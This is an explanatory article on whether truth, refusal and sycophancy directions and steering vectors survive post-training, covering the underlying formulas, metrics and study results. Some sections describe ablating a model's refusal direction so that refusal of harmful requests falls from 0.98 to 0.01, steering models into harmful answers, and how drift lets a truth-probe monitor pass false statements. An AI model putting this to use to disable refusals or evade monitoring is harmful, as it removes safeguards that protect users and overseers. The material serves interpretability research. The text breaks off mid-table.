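# Do Concept Directions Survive Post-Training? Steering Vectors Compared Across Supervised Fine-Tuning, Preference Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning

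## What is a concept direction, and what does post-training do to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some human concepts correspond to directions in the space of these activations. A concept direction is a vector along which activations differ depending on whether a concept is present. The concept might be truth, refusal, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers can use such a vector to estimate from the activations whether a model is processing a true statement, or to steer the model's behaviour without retraining it.

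Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which yields a base model. They then put it through further rounds of training, together called post-training, to turn it into a usable assistant or problem-solver. Each round changes the weights that produce the activations, so a direction found before a round may no longer work after it.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*).

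Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write it as follows, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ and some details, such as normalisation, left out:

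$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so layer 20 still receives what layer 10 added unless a layer in between cancels it. The same is true of a vector that a researcher adds.

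The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode many concepts as directions in their activation space, and that the strength of a concept is given by how far the activation lies along its direction. The idea grew out of word embeddings, older systems with one fixed vector per word, in which adding and subtracting vectors captured relations such as gender and tense. Researchers have since reported directions in transformers for many concepts, such as truth, refusal and sentiment. The hypothesis is still unproven and probably doesn't hold equally well for every concept. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single direction is too crude an approximation for some behaviours.

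### Extracting a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for truth, using true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the labelled statements: Toronto is in Canada (true), Chicago is in Canada (false), and so on.
2. Choose a layer and a token at which to read. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, one position and layer at a time, and watched how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". The copies that mattered included those at the end of the statement, over its last word and the punctuation after it. For LLaMA-2-13B they settled on the full stop at layer 15.
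3. Run the model on every statement and save the residual stream at that spot, which gives one vector per statement.
4. Average the vectors for the true statements, average those for the false ones, and subtract.

The result is the difference in means:

$$d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 2) on true statements and (−1, −1) on false ones. Then $d$ = (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the unit vector $\hat{d}$, which has the same direction but length 1, is (0.8, 0.6).

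A common alternative is to fit a logistic regression that separates the two classes. The regression can give a worse direction even when it classifies well. If an unrelated feature overlaps with truth in the activation space, fitting tilts the boundary to avoid the interference, and the resulting vector no longer points along the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means vectors usually had the larger effect on a model's outputs.

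Difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two sets, not only the intended concept. For example, true statements about cities also tend to be more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and probability for LLaMA-2-70B. For negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the correlation was −0.63, so mixing both kinds of statement helps to separate truth from plausibility. Two studies that use different statements can therefore report different vectors as the "truth direction".

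### Reading and steering

To read a concept, one projects an activation on the direction and compares the result with a threshold:

$$s(x) = \hat{d}^{\top}x$$

In the toy example, the true average projects to 3.6 and the false average to −1.4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 1.1. A new statement with activation (2, 1) projects to 2.2 and is classified as true. The projection and threshold together form a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept from activations. Marks and Tegmark turn the projection into a probability by centring the data and computing $\sigma(d^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

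To steer, one adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, and the direction then serves as a steering vector:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the average false activation, (−1, −1), becomes the average true activation, (3, 2). Marks and Tegmark applied this shift to the model's activations for false statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and checked whether the model then labelled them true. A negative $\alpha$ shifts activations in the opposite direction.

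The third operation, ablation, removes the component along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

Ablating $\hat{d}$ from (2, 1) gives (0.24, −0.32), whose projection on $\hat{d}$ is zero. The midpoint between the classes is not at zero, so ablation also removes what the true and false activations had in common along $\hat{d}$. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer but ablate at every layer, so that no later layer can write the direction back. They apply both interventions at all tokens.

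Steering is less reliable than it looks from these formulas. As Braun notes, a vector that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others, and large values of $\alpha$ degrade the text.

### Three ways to train a model further

In what follows $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

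**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce given answers. From a dataset $D$ of prompts and answers, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning goes through each answer token by token and makes each token more probable given the text before it. People or other models have usually written the answers. For *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024), an openly documented set of post-trained models, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to the new mathematics problems and a Claude model wrote the Python solutions. The loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, so only a small learning rate and a short training run keep it there.

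**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The older approach trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to maximise its score, minus a KL penalty, a term that penalises output probabilities for moving away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. For any reward $R$, the best possible model under that penalised objective is

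$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, which is very expensive to estimate. But in the standard statistical model of preferences only the difference between two rewards matters, and since both answers share a prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling during training:

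$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which the model's log-probability for an answer exceeds the reference model's. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, serves as an anchor. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to make the loss small. The anchor is a loose constraint because the loss depends only on the gap between $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$, so both answers can become less probable together. Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the SFT model, so that the model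 trains on its own text, but developers often use other models' answers.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** supplies no answers at all. The model writes its own, and an automatic check, such as comparing the final number with the known solution, decides whether each one earns a reward. In the form that Lambert and colleagues give it, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

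where $v$ is a fixed positive number (they chose 10) if the answer passes and 0 if it fails.

The objective leaves open how to compute the updates. The most common choice is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt a recent copy of the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's score is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

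If two answers out of eight pass, with reward 1 for a pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass, or all fail, there is nothing to learn from that prompt. GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big\}$$

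Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability under the copy of the model that generated the answer. Clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in one round of updates, and the KL term limits how far the model drifts over the whole run. The original GRPO runs took their rewards from a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version that counts as RLVR, which uses a pass-or-fail check instead.

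*DeepSeekMath* also describes the methods in the same terms. All of them change the weights to raise or lower the log-probability of some text, and they differ in where the text comes from and what coefficient multiplies it. In SFT the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. DPO raises the log-probability of one answer and lowers that of another. GRPO does the same with answers the model has just generated. The source of the text matters because an answer written by someone else can contain wording that the model gave almost no probability and so would seldom sample itself.

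### The usual order, and the open checkpoints

Open pipelines usually start with a base model and apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Each stage starts from its parent, the checkpoint (saved weights) that the previous stage produced. For a long time, many developers released only the final model, sometimes with its base, so outsiders could at best measure the combined effect of all the stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the makers of the leading closed models publish even less about their training.

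Three releases changed this. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and published a checkpoint after each of the three stages. Walsh and colleagues applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2 and also released the training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, did the same for a later family with several branches. Its Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, its Instruct models answer directly, and both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Another branch, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

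Researchers can use these checkpoints to run the same statements through a parent model and its child, which share an architecture and a vector length, and attribute any difference to one training stage. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) took this approach with OLMo 2 and an updated Tülu 3 in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. More recent studies cover many model families. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses stage-by-stage releases of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, among others, and *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints from seven lineages.

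A stage's name says less about its content than one might expect, as two of the recipes show.

| | Tülu 3 (8B) | OLMo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the DPO pairs | Some from its own SFT model, most from other models | Preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | PPO, GRPO's predecessor, which trains a second network to estimate expected reward | A modified GRPO |
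| KL penalty during reinforcement learning | Yes, β = 0.05 | None |
| Source of reward | Automatic checks only | Automatic checks, plus a language model that grades chat answers |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | About 30,000 | About 105,000 |

So the RLVR stage had an anchor in one family and no explicit one in the other, and the DPO stage of OLMo 3 Think trained on none of the model's own text. The stages also differ in size. The Tülu 3 mix had about 939,000 prompts for SFT, compared with roughly 271,000 preference pairs for the 8B model. Even the base models had some exposure to post-training-style data, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the last part of pretraining. Which base model a release descends from also needs checking. *Coopshift* notes that the SFT release of InternLM2, a Chinese model family, descends from a checkpoint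 named InternLM2-Base and not from the separately released InternLM2-7B, which had additional pretraining.

### Why survival matters in practice

Anyone who has built a probe or steering vector on one checkpoint has to decide whether to reuse it or rebuild it for the next checkpoint. This decision recurs with leading models because their developers train them in many successive rounds.

Rebuilding a concept direction after post-training requires labelled data and a new search. Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate vector for every layer and for several token positions, then use held-out prompts to test the effects of adding and removing each one. Reusing the original direction requires neither new data nor a search, but it can fail unnoticed because the projection formula returns a number for any vector with the right number of dimensions.

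Suppose that, in the toy example, a round of training shifted all activations by 3 units along $\hat{d}$. True and false statements would be just as far apart along the direction as before. But the average false statement would now project to 1.6, above the old threshold of 1.1, so a monitor (a probe left running to flag false statements) would pass most false statements as true. A steering vector would still work after that shift, because the step from false to true is the same. If training instead rotated the direction, the old vector would push the model partly along some other axis, with untested effects.

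## How can one tell whether a direction has survived?

Saying that a base model's truth direction survived supervised fine-tuning could mean several things. It could mean that some probe can still tell true statements from false ones, that a newly computed direction points the same way as before, that the two classes are still as far apart, that the old direction still classifies statements correctly, or that it still steers the model. Some of these can hold while others fail, so two studies of the same checkpoint can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

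In what follows, "old" refers to the parent checkpoint and "new" to the checkpoint trained from it.

### Five measures

**Decodability** is how well a linear probe, fitted afresh on the new checkpoint, can read the concept there. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it:

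$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

If three true statements score 5, 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The test examples must be held out from the probe's training, because a probe with thousands of weights can separate a few hundred training examples under almost any labelling.

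**Direction similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the old direction and the new one:

$$\cos(d_{\text{old}}, d_{\text{new}}) = \frac{d_{\text{old}}^{\top} d_{\text{new}}}{\|d_{\text{old}}\|\,\|d_{\text{new}}\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing directions between a parent model and its child makes sense because the child starts from the parent's weights and so inherits its coordinates.

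**The separation ratio** compares the distance between the class means after training with the distance before. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, define it as

$$\frac{\|\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}\|_{\text{new}}}{\|\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}\|_{\text{old}}}$$

A value below 1 means that training has moved the two averages closer together.

**Probe transfer** applies the old direction to the new checkpoint's activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, express the result as a share of what the new checkpoint's own probe achieves, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would give. They devised the ratio for pairs of unrelated models, but it works equally well for two checkpoints:

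$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(d_{\text{old}}) - \tfrac12}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}(d_{\text{new}}) - \tfrac12}$$

**Steering transfer** is the corresponding ratio for behaviour, where $S_{\text{new}}(d)$ is the change in the new checkpoint's behaviour when one adds $d$ to its activations:

$$\rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{S_{\text{new}}(d_{\text{old}})}{S_{\text{new}}(d_{\text{new}})}$$

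Each study has to choose its own $S$. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked models to label statements and used $P$, the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, they measure the effect of steering as $(\tilde{P} - P)/(1 - P)$, where $\tilde{P}$ is the value under steering. This is the shift as a fraction of the largest possible shift, so steering that moves $P$ from −0.6 to 0.68 scores 0.8. They also distinguish forward transfer (from the base model to the post-trained one) from backward transfer (the reverse), and one can succeed where the other fails.

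The two vectors in the ratio must steer with equal strength, which means at least scaling them to the same length. Sadeghi and Becker use a stricter test. They use the KL divergence to measure how far each vector shifts the model's next-token predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compare vectors at the same shift. A random vector is a useful control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know", the real vector raised abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure, while a random vector that shifted the Wikipedia predictions equally raised them by 1 to 9 points.

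Showing that a direction still works as a probe after post-training does not show that it still works for steering, because a good probe can be a poor steering vector even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions that runs from the plain difference in means to a version corrected for how much activations vary within each class. For truthfulness, the best probe in the family had an AUROC of about 0.96, but directions near it changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did at equal side effect. The difference in means was a mediocre probe, with AUROCs of 0.60–0.89 across truthfulness and sentiment. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, though an intermediate direction steered better than both. A claim that a direction transfers is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of direction and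 whether it was used for probing or steering.

### A worked example

Suppose a concept's class means lie 10 noise standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction. Training keeps the means 10 apart but rotates the line between them, so the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.45. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports an average cosine of about that size for one small model after GRPO.

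For bell-shaped noise, a gap of $g$ standard deviations gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The difference between two noisy scores has mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$.) A fresh probe sees the full gap of 10 and misranks fewer than one pair in a trillion. The old direction picks up only the part of the gap that lies along it, 10 × 0.45 = 4.5, which still gives an AUROC of about 0.999. With an original gap of 2, the same rotation does real damage.

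| | Gap of 10 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction similarity | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Separation ratio | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC of a fresh probe | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Gap along the old direction | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| AUROC of the old direction | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Probe transfer | Over 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Steering transfer, if only the part along the new axis counts | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A probe can therefore remain useful even when the cosine is low. If the classes started far enough apart, the gap between them along the old direction can shrink by more than half, and that direction can still sort nearly every pair correctly.

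A wide gap does not protect steering in this way. A push of length 1 along the old direction moves the activation by 0.45 along the new direction and by 0.89 at right angles to it. If only the movement along the new direction changes behaviour, the old vector has 45% of the new one's effect. Sadeghi and Becker tested a similar prediction within single models, adjusting for how strongly each vector could be applied at the same level of side effects. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, but for Gemma the measured effects were sometimes twice as large as predicted. The 0.45 in the table is at best a rough estimate of the old vector's relative effect, and the movement at right angles may have its own effects.

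Decodability in the left-hand column would be 1.0 whether the axis had stayed fixed or turned by 90 degrees because, as Nabi points out, the calculation uses only the new activations and the new direction. Perfect decodability is evidence that the information is still there, but not that an old probe or steering vector still works.

AUROC also flattens out near 1, which hides losses. Converting it back into a gap, $g = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, corrects for this. By this measure, the old direction keeps 45% of the gap in both columns. But the conversion fails when the measured AUROC is exactly 1, since all gaps above about 6 look the same in a test set of ordinary size.

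Real noise is also larger in some directions than in others. If activations now vary a lot along the old direction, it will classify worse than the table suggests.

### What counts as a low cosine?

Two random arrows on a sheet of paper often point in similar directions. In thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. To see why, choose coordinates so that one of the directions is the first axis. Its cosine with a random unit vector is then that vector's first coordinate. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$ and the typical size of a coordinate is

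$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions, the width of Nabi's model, and 0.016 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.45 in 1,024 dimensions means the direction has turned 63 degrees, which is a large change, but the cosine is still more than 14 times what chance would give, so the new direction is far from a random replacement.

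This chance baseline is probably too easy to beat. The $1/\sqrt{d}$ figure assumes that no direction in the space is special, which isn't true of activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that Gemma's difference in means had a large component that helped with neither classification nor steering. If a parent and child model shared such a component, the cosine between their directions would be high for reasons unrelated to the concept. A tougher baseline is the cosine between the old direction for one concept and the new direction for an unrelated one.

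Two vectors for the same concept can have a cosine well below 1 even when training has changed nothing. Within a single checkpoint, Nabi compared the difference in means with the weights of a logistic regression. Their cosine averaged 0.85 and fell to roughly 0.75 in the middle layers, where both separated the classes almost perfectly. Braun found that different prompt formats gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. The most extreme case is in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which compares steering directions from a probing method with directions learned by fine-tuning. On one instruction-following task, their average cosines were 0.01 to 0.03, about what random vectors would give, yet the two methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks.

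The cosine between directions from two checkpoints is thus informative only if both directions were extracted using the same texts, token position, layer and method. Even then, estimation error keeps the cosine below 1 for a direction that has not changed.

### Shifts, rescaling and rotation

A uniform shift of all activations can make an old threshold useless, but it leaves AUROC unchanged because it moves every score along $\hat{d}$ by the same amount, keeping their order. In the example with a gap of 10 and a threshold midway between the classes, a shift of 7 towards the true side cuts accuracy on a balanced test set from 100% to 51%, while AUROC stays at 1.0. Studies that report accuracy, as Du and colleagues do, can therefore disagree with studies that report AUROC. After such a shift, the monitor can keep its direction and needs only a new threshold.

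Rotation has no effect on the separation ratio. A rotation $R$ preserves lengths, so $\|Rd\| = \|d\|$ and the ratio is exactly 1 even if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. The ratio can also fall when the classes are as easy to separate as before. If training shrinks every activation by 20%, the ratio is 0.8, but the noise shrinks by 20% too. Scale is quite arbitrary in these models. Sadeghi and Becker report typical activation lengths, at similar relative depths, of about 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, 40 for Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 for Gemma 3 12B. A parent and child should differ far less than that, but it would still be safer to divide each distance by the spread within the classes before taking the ratio, which Elcock and colleagues do not do.

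### Did the concept move, or did everything move?

If the cosine between a concept's directions before and after post-training is low, training may have rearranged the whole activation space, giving every concept new coordinates. It may instead have changed only how the model encodes that one concept. The cosine alone is not enough to tell which happened.

A linear map can distinguish the two cases. One runs the same texts through both checkpoints, chooses texts unrelated to the concept, and finds the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best predict the new activations from the old:

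$$h_{\text{new}}(x) \approx M\,h_{\text{old}}(x) + b$$

$M$ captures how the space as a whole has changed, so one then compares $M d_{\text{old}}$ with $d_{\text{new}}$. If the cosine rises from 0.45 to nearly 1, the concept's direction changed with the rest of the space. If it stays at 0.45 while the directions for other concepts align, training changed this concept's direction in particular.

For activations of width 4,096, $M$ has about 17 million entries, so a map fitted on the concept's own examples can fit the change one is looking for and so hide it. The other concepts are needed to check the map's fit, because a map that fits badly will make every concept look as if it had changed.

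Nabi uses a cruder check that needs no map. This measure, called representation drift, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the old and new activations for the same input. High drift means the space has moved in general, although adding the same vector to all activations raises it too.

Steering vectors and probes go through a map differently, as Sadeghi and Becker show. A steering vector is a displacement. If the old activation moves by $\delta$, the mapped activation moves by $M\delta$, and the offset cancels. A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a score, so to use it on the new checkpoint one first has to translate new activations back into old coordinates. With a reverse map $h_{\text{old}} \approx M' h_{\text{new}} + b'$, the score becomes

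$$d^{\top} h_{\text{old}} \approx (M'^{\top} d)^{\top} h_{\text{new}} + \text{constant}$$

and the translated probe is $M'^{\top} d$. Suppose training doubled every activation. A steering vector would have to double as well, but the weights of a probe would have to halve to give the same scores.

The two rules give the same vector for a pure rotation. Restricting the map to rotations and reflections also limits overfitting, since such a map cannot stretch one concept's vector to make it fit. Finding the best one is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits such a map on the vectors for some words, then steers with the vectors for other words that share no stem with them. Its controls include a random direction and a rotation fitted to wrongly paired words.

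Most published work on transferring steering vectors through maps links different models, which share no coordinates. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between small and large models of the same family. They transferred vectors that make a model reply in another language between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and divided each vector's effect by that of the receiving model's own vector. The ratios clustered near 0 and near 1, so the vectors for some languages kept almost all of their effect and others almost none, a difference that an average would have hidden.

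*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) likewise uses a small model's vectors to steer a large one. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) derives the map from the vectors that models use to convert final activations into token scores. Vectors mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model mostly had effects similar to those of the original vectors.

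The main question for survival after post-training is whether one map can serve many concepts. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested this on eleven concepts and three chat models. They fitted a map on the texts for one concept and used it to transfer the vector for another. They report that steering with the transferred vector beat no steering in 199 of 216 cases. Steering with a random map or no map mostly did worse than no steering.

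But doing better than no steering is a weak test. When the map was fitted on texts about harmfulness, the harmfulness vector made the receiving models produce harmful answers 88–98% of the time, with an average of 94% over the six model pairs. When the map was fitted on a different concept, the range was 32–94% and the average was 51%. This suggests that much of the change of coordinates between models is the same across concepts, but much is also specific to each concept or to the texts used for fitting.

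Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps between models from three families, using only neutral text. The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, or 65–79% of the gap between the classes. The carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes on the AUROC scale in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of that loss probably comes from the maps, which predicted activations less well on the concept texts than on neutral text. A parent and child should be much easier to map onto each other than two unrelated models, so if one concept fails to carry over between them while others succeed, that is stronger evidence that training changed the concept.

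### Five outcomes

Together, the measures separate five things that can happen to a concept direction. It can stay the same. It can rotate, and a linear map then helps to tell whether the rest of the space rotated too. It can be compressed, so that the classes sit closer together on the same axis. It can become disconnected from behaviour, so that a probe still reads the concept but later layers no longer use it. Or the model can lose the distinction between the classes altogether.

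Disconnection is easy to miss because it does not change the first four measures. The steering ratio does not reveal it either, since that ratio divides one near-zero effect by another. Detecting disconnection requires measuring steerability, the raw change in behaviour under steering.

| Outcome | Decodability | Direction similarity | Separation ratio | Probe transfer | Steering transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
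| Kept | High | Near the noise ceiling | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Rotated | High | Low | About 1 | High if the gap was wide, low if it was narrow | Reduced, roughly in line with the cosine |
| Compressed | Lower, unless the noise shrank too | High | Below 1 | About 1, but the old threshold may fail | About 1 at equal strength |
| Disconnected from behaviour | High | Can be high | Can be about 1 | Can be about 1 | Meaningless, since neither vector has much effect |
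| Lost | Near 0.5 | Near that of unrelated directions | Well below 1, though sampling error keeps it above 0 | Meaningless, since no probe beats chance | Meaningless if neither vector has a specific effect |

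## Why do truthfulness directions carry over when refusal directions often do not?

In Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues found that the base model's truthfulness direction works about as well in post-trained models as those models' own truthfulness directions, while its refusal direction mostly fails. A likely reason is that base models can already tell true statements from false ones and answer accordingly, but seldom refuse anything. Post-training would therefore have to build most of the refusal behaviour, but could leave the representation of truth largely unchanged. The evidence supports part of this account, but the truthfulness and refusal experiments differed in more than the concept, and those other differences might also explain the result.

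### Truthfulness in Llama and Mistral

Du and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their makers' Instruct versions. For each family they added a model post-trained with SFT alone, on one of the Tülu datasets. They computed differences in means from simple true and false statements on six topics. Each test held out one topic and computed the direction from the other five, so a direction specific to cities would have done badly on animals.

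To choose a layer, they repeated Marks and Tegmark's copying test, which maps where copying an activation changes the answer. For the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or more in nearly every case. They chose layer 12 for Llama and layer 13 for Mistral, and always used the last token of the input.

The table gives results for the two Instruct models. In each cell, the first number is for the Instruct model's own direction, and the second is for the base model's direction applied to the Instruct model. Steering effects are fractions of the largest possible shift.

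| Held-out topic | Llama: probe accuracy (%) | Llama: steering effect | Mistral: probe accuracy (%) | Mistral: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65 / 95.91 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 95.90 / 95.82 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Spanish words | 95.18 / 98.94 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 84.11 / 88.83 | 0.87 / 0.89 |
| Inventors | 88.73 / 92.18 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 87.93 / 90.23 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75 / 96.46 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 99.09 / 98.93 | 0.67 / 0.68 |
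| Element symbols | 96.18 / 95.13 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 79.87 / 84.19 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Scientific facts | 82.47 / 80.86 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 76.09 / 76.27 | 0.63 / 0.64 |

The base direction loses at most 2.3 points of accuracy and often gains some. On the Llama SFT model the differences are smaller, from −0.4 to +2.2 points for probing and 0.01 to 0.02 for steering. Du and colleagues also report high cosine similarities between the directions from all three Llama checkpoints. Training appears to have preserved the direction by every measure they used.

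There are reasons to be cautious about these steering results. Across the three post-trained models, the base vector steered at least as well as the model's own in 17 of 18 comparisons. It would be odd for another checkpoint's vector to be that reliably better. Du and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so the base vectors may have steered better because they were longer, which could hide a modest rotation. They also dropped the Mistral SFT model from these tests because it performed no better than guessing. That may have been a fault of this particular model, but it leaves only one checkpoint as evidence on SFT alone.

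The statements were also easy and impersonal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and tested them on sycophantic answers. The AUROC was about 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but fell to 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A probe trained on sycophantic answers still worked very well in the 70B chat model, so the model had not lost the information. Post-training had moved its representation of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. A direction for plain factual truth can therefore survive in the sense that Du and colleagues tested and still become worse at detecting lies.

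### Refusal in the same study

For refusal, Du and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They used Arditi and colleagues' search to pick the layer and token position for each checkpoint. They described the cosine similarity between the base model's vector and those of the two trained models as "very low".

They then tested each vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The refusal score is the share of responses that start with a stock phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

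| | Base model | Tülu SFT model | Meta's Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests**, no intervention | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Base vector removed | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| SFT vector removed | – | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Instruct vector removed | – | – | 0.01 |
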